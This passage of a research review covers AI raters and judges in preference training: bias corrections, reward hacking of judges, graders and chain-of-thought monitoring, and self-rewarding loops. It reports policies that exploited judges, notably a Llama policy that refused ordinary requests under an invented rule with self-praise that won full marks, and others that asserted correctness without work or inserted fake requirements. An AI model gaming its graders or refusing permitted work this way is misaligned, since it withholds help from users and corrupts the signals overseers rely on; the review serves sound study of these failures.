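a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI rater's bias. The same formula applies to estimating a share. With a lean of 15 points and 400 human labels, a should be about 0.98, so the developer should correct almost all of the lean. With a lean of 1 point, a should be about 0.2, because correcting so small an error would add more noise than it removed bias. With a lean of 15 points but only 20 human labels, a should be about 0.7.

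Nobody knows the size of the bias in advance, so the method adjusts a and b during training. It compares gradients from two halves of the human-labelled batch, so that chance errors in one half aren't counted as bias. The theory assumes the human-labelled pairs and the large pool come from the same distribution. If they don't, ABC-Align has no weights to adjust for the difference, unlike Xia and colleagues' methods.

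Frankel and colleagues tested it on the Skywork preference dataset by training the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 78,000 pairs. In one experiment, 5% of these pairs kept their original labels and another reward model labelled the rest. The last four columns show how often each trained reward model agreed on new pairs with the dataset's own labels, which served as the gold standard.

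| AI rater | AI rater's agreement with gold | Original 5% only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Model with an untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These AI raters make their own kinds of mistakes, so they test the effect of systematic bias better than random label flips do. Once the AI rater's agreement with people fell to 66%, pooling all the labels did worse than using the original 5% alone. ABC-Align did best in every row.

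The last row is hard to explain, however. An untrained rater that agrees with the gold standard no more often than chance should provide no useful signal, so the theory predicts that ABC-Align would fall back to the unbiased correction. Instead, it scored 5 points higher. ABC-Align also did better with the rater at 74% agreement than with the one at 82%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from something other than the content of the AI labels, such as steadier training.

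In the other experiments, the researchers flipped labels at random. With 20% of labels flipped and only 1% original (about 780 pairs), ABC-Align reached 77%, compared with 70% for the unbiased correction and 64% for the original labels alone. They also trained a whole 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on another dataset, UltraFeedback, with 10% of labels flipped. ABC-Align reached 72% there with 5% original labels, while training on original labels alone reached 68% with six times as many original labels.

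They also tried it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The task was school mathematics, with a rule that checks the final answer replacing human labels and a noisy reward model replacing the AI rater. The policy solved 72.1% of new problems when the rule was applied to 5% of prompts, and 75.2% when it was applied to 30%. The unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

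Whether to accept some bias depends on why the developer wanted people's judgments. If those judgments are evidence about which answer is correct, a slightly biased but steadier estimate may be better. If people have authority in Coyne's sense, a low value of a shifts weight from their decision to the machine's, and greater precision doesn't justify that.

### Choosing which comparisons go to people

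Both corrections rely on a random sample of human labels, but many of those labels go to pairs the AI rater would have judged correctly. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, makes better use of a fixed budget by sending selected comparisons to people and the rest to a language model.

Routing requires a guess about where a human label will be most useful. Liu, Shi and Sun describe statistical methods that choose the comparison and the rater together. The learner learns most from a comparison when the two responses differ clearly in their features but it is still uncertain which one the rater will prefer. Most of these methods represent a rater's reliability with a single number, which sets how closely the rater's choices follow the true reward. This number can account for random errors, but not for a consistent preference for long answers.

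Routing also makes correction harder, because the pairs sent to people are no longer typical. Suppose the AI rater is 15 points too low overall but 30 points too low on the difficult pairs that a developer sends to people. Adding 30 points to its overall figure of 45% gives 75%, when the correct figure is 60%. The developer can avoid this by recording each pair's chance of selection and giving more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be chosen, though this can't account for pairs that had no chance of selection. Another option is to measure the error on a small random sample set aside for that purpose.

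### When the correction fails

The same mistake can occur without any routing. A developer might estimate the correction from human labels on short English questions, then apply it to medical advice in Portuguese. Xia and colleagues' weights don't help here, because they adjust for which model wrote the responses, not for different prompts or raters. Even a properly random sample can miss a rare problem. If the AI rater is badly biased on 1% of prompts, a sample of 400 will contain about four of them.

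The weights can also become unusable. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If one model gives each token of a 100-token response a 10% higher probability than another model does, the ratio for the whole response is almost 14,000, and a single human label can dominate the correction. DIPO limits the size of the weights to prevent this. Its guarantee assumes that the weights never reach the limits, and when they do, some of the bias returns.

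Training makes the human sample less representative of the policy's responses. DDPO and ABC-Align's experiments with reward models and DPO take every pair from a fixed dataset, so the correction measures the AI rater's errors only on those responses, not on the new ones the policy learns to write. DIPO collects AI judgments on the policy's current responses but corrects them with the old human labels, using weights that grow more extreme as the policy moves away from the responses people labeled.

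The mathematics experiment avoided this problem because the rule could check the policy's latest answers at every step. If people did the checking, they would have to label answers throughout training.

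## Models that learn to exploit an AI judge

The corrections described so far measure an AI judge's errors on responses already collected. They may not prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores on new responses by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

A judge can agree closely with the gold standard on a fixed test set and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes except on one unusual kind of response, which it scores 1 point above all the others, and the starting policy writes that kind once in 1,000 times. A test set of 738 responses would probably contain one example or none, so the judge would look almost perfect. But with τ = 0.1, the best policy under RLHF's objective multiplies the odds of the unusual response by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and writes it 96% of the time. Training shifts the policy toward the responses that the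 judge overrates most, and these may barely affect test accuracy because it is an average over typical responses.

### A language model as the gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges' test results with what happened when policies trained on the judges' scores. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model as the gold standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and readable reasoning. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored responses to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

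Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for giving scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. Reinforcement learning mainly stopped them from producing garbled output, so most of their scoring ability came from imitation.

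Three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then served as policies. Each was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on one judge's scores. During training, both that judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

No person rated the quality of any response in this experiment. A high gold score means that gpt-oss-120b gave the response a high rating, and people might have rated it differently.

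### Similar test results, opposite training results

With judges that gave only a score, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell steeply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising to the end. The table shows these results alongside each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test responses. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

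| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation step | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation step | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, very short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | High |

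Agreement didn't predict which judges worked. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a much smaller one succeeded with agreement almost four points lower. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges had opposite results, although their agreement differed by less than a point.

The rubrics in the second row, which gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, raised the agreement of a 14-billion-parameter judge without fine-tuning from 41.7 to 60.9, but they did not stop policies from exploiting the fine-tuned one. Policies did better by the gold standard when the 8-billion-parameter judges reasoned for longer, with average lengths of about 43, 200 and 982 tokens. However, policies trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined, though less severely than those trained on its score-only counterpart.

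### What the high scores were for

The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues found that by then the Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests, making up a rule that forbade them, and adding text that praised the refusal and seemed to come from outside the response. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected.

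One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the response contained nothing adversarial. Models trained on human approval can also mislead people, but someone who asked for an essay would be very unlikely to give a refusal full marks.

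Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential to the reasoning judges' success. Their experiment leaves two explanations open. Imitating the reasoning may have made the small judges better at recognising quality, or it may have given them gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so that whatever misled the training judge also misled the gold judge. The inspected outputs favour the second explanation, at least for the Llama policy late in training. A falling gold score can expose errors that only the training judge makes, but not errors that both judges make.

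A third model made some of the same errors. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the same Llama policy's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, and it compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one by one. The other two policies won less often, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

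They also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. This took roughly six times as long on the same hardware because the judge had to compare each response with every other response to the prompt. The policy learned to add requirements that its own response met to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked down the competing response for missing them. The policy scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just below OpenAI's much more capable o3 at 86.8%.

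### Which flaw a policy finds first

Liu and colleagues found the exploits by reading outputs after training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict exploits before training. Their judges had the narrower job of comparing a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer and accepting or rejecting it. Some judges accept responses without any mathematics, such as a bare assertion that the answer is right. The researchers studied 14 such patterns, all known from earlier work. Their gold standard was a rule-based program that checked the final answer.

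A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces a response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into a number they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts (its false positive rate). Exposure is the number of responses per step that the judge would wrongly reward at the start of training. With N = 256, three invented patterns might compare as follows.

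| Pattern | Policy writes it (p) | Judge accepts it (f) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |

The policy should exploit A first, although the judge accepts B more readily and the policy writes C more often.

Both rates can be estimated with little compute. The researchers gave each judge every pattern as the answer to 471 problems, and sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of training problems, about 5% of what a training run generates. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these amounts across three starting policies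 so that they did not depend on how readily a judge accepted the pattern.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps each and used seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of all outputs that were wrong, fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false positive rate in only 6 and was the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2.

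The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The researchers added six runs with new starting policies and only two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates predicted different first exploits. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. It also roughly predicted the timing, because the time until a pattern rose sharply was close to inversely proportional to its exposure. The formula fitted to the main runs would put pattern A's rise at around step 90, with an error of up to a factor of nearly two in either direction.

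Exposure describes the starting policy, so it gives little information about later exploits. Once one pattern makes up most of the policy's output, another can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. In all six runs with a second exploit, the second had a higher false positive rate than the first.

### Accuracy and false acceptance

In this study too, a judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tuned version of another judge in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, judged 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

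The judge xVerify-0.5B-I, which has only half a billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Its accuracy was 98.5%, slightly below the 98.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which policies did exploit.

The false positive rate alone predicts exploitation almost as well as exposure does. In a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern has the higher false positive rate about 94% of the time and the higher exposure about 97% of the time. A developer who only wants to know whether a judge is vulnerable could learn most of that from the judge alone. The policy's habits matter more for predicting which flaw it will exploit first.

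### Why hard prompts favour exploits

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if the policy had solved it five to seven times. Policies with planted patterns exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones.

GRPO's arithmetic offers an explanation. It divides each response's lead over its group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response receives an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces it, of

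√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. A worthless response that the judge accepts therefore pushes the policy more than twice as strongly on hard problems, where most honest attempts fail. On easy problems, correct answers earn the same reward and are far more common. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of two sources. However, the gap in acceptance rates remained when the researchers looked at one source alone.

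Developers can't solve this just by dropping the hard prompts, because those are the ones where a policy has the most left to learn.

### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six additional ones. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used one of the most vulnerable judges. Without planting, the policy produced the patterns so rarely that their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every such response. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. The results therefore support exposure as an explanation of which flaw spreads first, but they don't show how often flaws spread in ordinary training. They also come from one small policy and from maths problems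 with whole-number answers.

Liu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges without any planting. Their runs were up to four times as long, their policies were larger, and their prompts were general instructions with no reference answer. Any of these differences could matter. Exposure would probably not have predicted the Llama policy's strategy, because calculating it requires a list of patterns to look for. The starting model presumably never wrote the full combination of refusal, invented rule and self-praise, so the measured rate of that combination would have been zero.

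### Defences

The KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge, and the gold score declined every time.

Warning the judge didn't work either. The scoring instructions already required judges to treat any response written to manipulate the score as very poor. After finding the Llama policy's strategy, Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target it, but the model still failed to detect it after several attempts.

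Blocking a known exploit with a fixed rule protects only briefly if the judge has other flaws. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, automatically rejecting one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern that had spread first. Another took its place, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs they blocked the judge's most obvious flaw, the pattern with the highest false positive rate. This didn't help, because the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run.

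Choosing a judge that already rejects these patterns is more promising. Besides xVerify, the researchers checked the much newer Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, although they did not train a policy against it. Such a judge is easier to find when it can compare responses with a correct answer. An essay has no reference answer, so the judge has to assess the whole text, including anything the policy adds to influence the judge.

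Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges or prompts together, training judges on adversarial examples, and updating the judges' instructions as policies change. They did not test these ideas, and an exploit that works on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 is a reason to doubt that adding a second judge is enough. Reading samples did expose the problem in their experiment, and a person can read 100 responses in a few hours at most. The reading has to continue during the run because the Llama policy's outputs changed character only after hundreds of steps.

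### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

Many current models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Developers check it, either themselves or with software, for signs that a model is exploiting its training. If the judge also scores the reasoning, the policy can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that looks good. Penalizing the policy for revealing an exploit may teach it to stop mentioning the exploit while still using it.

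OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders, OpenAI's term for judges used in training, should not see the model's chain of thought and should be tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

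Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI already had a similar rule when it discovered that graders had scored the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a safety organisation outside OpenAI, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

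A grader that sees only the final answer may reward a trick that the reasoning openly describes. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its verdicts don't feed into the reward. Hiding the reasoning from the grader protects the reasoning as evidence but doesn't make the grader harder to exploit. It would have made no difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the policies answered directly and the judges' mistakes were about the answers.

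## Models that grade their own answers

In the experiments above, policies learned to exploit judges that stayed fixed during training. Self-rewarding training uses one model as both policy and judge, so every update changes both. If learning to write better answers also makes the model a better judge, each round can produce better labels for the next. But if the model makes the same mistake when it writes and when it judges, nothing in the loop will catch it.

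Lee and colleagues had already improved a model using scores from its own starting version. Self-rewarding training also updates the judge, replacing it with the newly trained model after each round.

### The self-rewarding loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained only to continue text.

1. Fine-tune the model on seed data from people. This included 3,200 prompts with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In the judging examples, people had ranked the answers, while a model had written the justifications and scores. The researchers kept only scores that matched the human ranking.
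2. Generate new prompts. A separate chat model, which stayed fixed, wrote these.
3. Have the current model write four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model score each answer three times out of 5, and average the scores. A written rubric awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, drop the prompt if they tie, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.
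6. Return to step 2 with the new model.

For the user panicking about a presentation, the model might give its four replies average scores of 4.7, 4.3, 3.7 and 2.3. DPO would then raise the probability of the first reply relative to the last, without using the middle two.

The loop ran twice after the seed training. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The researchers also tested the models as judges by measuring how often their ranking of two answers matched people's.

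| Training so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | not given | 65.1% | not given |
| Human-written answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| First self-rewarding round (3,964 pairs) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Second self-rewarding round (6,942 pairs) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. But most of the improvement in judging came from the human-ranked examples, which added 13.6 points before the first self-rewarding round, while the two rounds together added 3.0. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't measure how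 well the model judged its own answers.

Answers more than doubled in length, which could explain part of the higher win rate, since AI judges often favour longer answers. A third model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to determine when to stop each DPO run. Three of the researchers also compared answers to each of 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and models from later rounds won more often against the model trained only on human-written answers. This supports GPT-4's evaluation, but the test was small and was carried out by people who had designed the method.

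The self-rewarding rounds did not generally improve scores on tests with answer keys. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics. The training prompts had little to do with either subject.

### When a model's own scores can help

A common explanation of self-improvement is that a model can judge better than it can write. The exact condition is that, among the model's own answers to a prompt, the better ones must tend to receive higher scores. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap. They reweight the model's answers according to its scores and calculate how much the average quality changes:

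gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

Suppose u is an answer's true quality and w is its weight, which is determined by its score. The gap for a single prompt then equals Cov(w, u) / E[w], the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. The gap is positive exactly when weight and quality are positively correlated.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 correct and 30 wrong, so about 52% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of about 12 points over the original 40%. The model judges only 62% of its answers correctly, but training on the ones it keeps would still help. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time and accepts everything judges 90% of its answers correctly, but its gap is zero, because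 it filters nothing out. As with the judges that policies exploited, a judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether training on its judgments will help.

The answers also have to vary in quality, or selecting among them gains nothing, and training has to reproduce the quality of the selected answers.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models of up to 72 billion parameters, on tasks where an answer key or a rule could determine whether an answer was correct. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored them. The smallest models mostly had no positive gap on mathematics. In larger models, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computation used in initial training, as long as the models reasoned before scoring.

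The task made a large difference too. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, even Qwen-2 72B, which answered 41% correctly. Checking an answer required the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Qwen-2 7B had a gap of about zero, because it couldn't check solutions reliably either.

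The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when four Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on the school mathematics answers they had accepted, and the larger models took no longer than the smaller ones. Individual answers became more accurate, but the models became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. A likely reason is that the models rejected unusual correct answers, and training then made those answers rarer.

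### Judging that stops improving

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write answers but does not directly train it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by giving the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares judgments instead of answers.

For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers and judged each of them 11 times. The researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the model compared its judgments of that answer in pairs. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair for training the model to judge, alongside the usual pair of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers paired the shortest high-scoring answer with the longest low-scoring one.

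The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding training with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. Average answer length stayed at around 2,000 characters.

The judging itself improved less clearly. The researchers had GPT-4 check the best and worst of seven answers as the model ranked them.

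| Round | Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The meta-judge helped in the first two rounds, but by the fourth, the models trained with and without it agreed with GPT-4 equally often. An early rise in agreement with human rankings didn't last either. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes this to the growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test.

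The researchers trained the model as a judge only in the first two rounds because the meta-judge had developed its own biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge learned from those choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from excellent ones. Having the same model evaluate its own judgments had added another way for its preference for high scores to affect the training data.

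### Labels that are too confident

DPO requires one answer in each pair to be marked as better, even when both are equally good. The model then learns from a distinction that may be due to chance, and this affects how it judges answers in the next round. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *CREAM* that this could make smaller models worse.

Their models had about 7 billion parameters and were poor at written judging, so the researchers scored each answer by how much more probable it had become since the start of training. This score is closely related to the reward that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses. Their fix, CREAM, compares the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous round's ranking. It then calculates the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, and training uses this share as the certainty of every label. Five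 answers form ten pairs, so if the two models agree on eight on average, every label counts as an 80% preference instead of a certainty, like the graded labels in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Because the share is averaged over the whole round, it softens clear cases as much as doubtful ones.

The next table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys, covering science, common sense and school mathematics. The last column shows the accuracy when an external reward model, improved with the benchmarks' training answers, provides the scores instead of the model itself.

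| Starting model | Before | Self-rewarding, two rounds | CREAM, two rounds | External scores, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |

CREAM kept Llama-2 from collapsing but improved on the starting model by only about 1 point, while external scores added 10. The stronger Llama-3 model did slightly better with CREAM than with external scores.

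CREAM made the models' rankings much more consistent. Without it, successive versions of Llama-3 ordered only 39% and then 46% of pairs the same way, less often than chance. With it, the figures rose to 73% and 92%, but the rankings were still correct no more than about 70% of the time. Comparing two versions of one model can reveal preferences that change at random from round to round, but not a systematic bias. If both versions prefer padded answers, they will agree, and CREAM will treat their agreement as a sign that the ranking is reliable.

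### Best and worst answers that become alike

As a model improves, its worst answers improve too. DPO trains a model on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so the model learns little when the two are almost the same. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that over four self-rewarding rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

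Their fix uses answers from different stages of training. If the original fine-tuned model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, it becomes the rejected answer. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary, more advanced model. If that model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer for a second DPO run, which trains the model for the next round. Each round takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

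The figures below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Starting model | After fine-tuning | Best self-rewarding round | Best round with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

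The 3B model gained almost nothing from grading itself, with or without the repair. The 70B model gained about 16 points from ordinary self-rewarding. The repair added only 3 more, compared with 8 for the 8B model. For the 8B model, most of the repair's benefit came from the old rejected answers, which raised the win rate to 25.7% without the temporary model.

These win rates need some caution. Reporting each method's best round favours whichever method varies more from round to round. GPT-4o also screened the seed examples that taught the models to judge, so its standards influenced both the training and the test. On tasks with answer keys, the 8B model's gains were much smaller. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with self-rewarding and to 56.3% with the repair. The training didn't target mathematics, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o overrated the answers, but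 a threefold rise in win rate doesn't mean the model became three times as capable.

The model's own judging still limited the results. Both methods did better when the researchers replaced its scores with those of a 13-billion-parameter model trained for judging. A 6-billion-parameter version of that judge gave about the same results as self-judging.

### Essays that improved only by the model's own scores

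Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's standards drift away from people's, which none of these win rates measures directly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, people and a model graded the same texts. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 personal essays for college applications five times. One copy of the model judged the essay, giving written advice and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it in response. The judge's rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

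The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities degrees or jobs teaching humanities. Three of them graded each version under the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions or the judge's advice.

GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores started at about the same level, but GPT-3.5's rose well above the human ones. By the last revision, the human scores were falling while the model's stayed high. Both sets of scores showed continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. In one published example, the judge's feedback called for deeper reflection in a story about leading a school choral speaking team. The next version added two general sentences on trust and inspiration at the end, and the judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9.

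When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded the same essays without the history of advice and revisions, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model wasn't simply a lenient grader. Its scores diverged from the human ones when judge and writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

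GPT-4 also scored its revisions too generously, but human scores for its later versions went up as well. This experiment changed only the text in the models' context, not their weights, so it doesn't test self-rewarding training. It does show that a model's scores can drift from human judgment without any training, which makes scoring with a fresh copy of the judge an easy first check. That check might not work after self-rewarding training, because the shared errors could then be in the weights, and every fresh copy would have them.

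### What larger and newer models add

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but GPT-4 diverged less, which suggests that more capable models may drift less. The training results are similar. Larger models had more to gain from their own scores in Song and colleagues' tests, and Llama 3.1 70B gained more from ordinary self-rewarding than the 8B model did. But repetition still has a limit, since Qwen-1.5 models of every size ran out of useful signal after a few rounds. More capable judges can also have serious blind spots; gpt-oss-120b gave full marks to pointless refusals.

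Self-rewarding remained weak in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of scoring the whole answer.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat self-improvement as making a model's behaviour consistent with its own evaluations. They recommend combining this goal with correct data or an external reward, because a model can be consistent but useless. For example, a model that gives the same empty answer to every question and rates it highly has no inconsistency to correct.

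In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that training signals that come only from the model itself are often unstable and prone to drift. In their method, a stronger model writes one good answer to each prompt. The small model reads that answer, scores several of its own answers against it and trains on the resulting ranking. With eight candidates per prompt, the stronger model writes one answer instead of grading eight. Kou and colleagues report that this works better than imitating the stronger model or using it as the judge, with the same number of requests to the stronger model or fewer.

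People could write the reference answers instead, which would give the model a human standard to judge by. But they would have to write one for every training prompt, and having models grade themselves was meant to avoid this kind of work.

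## Rewards from agreement and confidence

Some training methods calculate a reward directly from a model's outputs, without a human or AI rater. They use either how often the model's answers to a question agree or how much probability the model gives them, so developers supply only the questions. Unlike self-grading against a rubric, these methods produce no written judgment that people can read and dispute.

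For an agreement reward, the policy answers the same question several times, and software finds the most common final answer. Responses that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. If eight attempts at a maths problem end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 20, the four that end in 12 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is correct. Software must detect when two answers are the same, so the method suits mathematics better than conversation. Eight replies to the user panicking about a presentation would all be worded differently, so software could not find a most common answer by counting matches.

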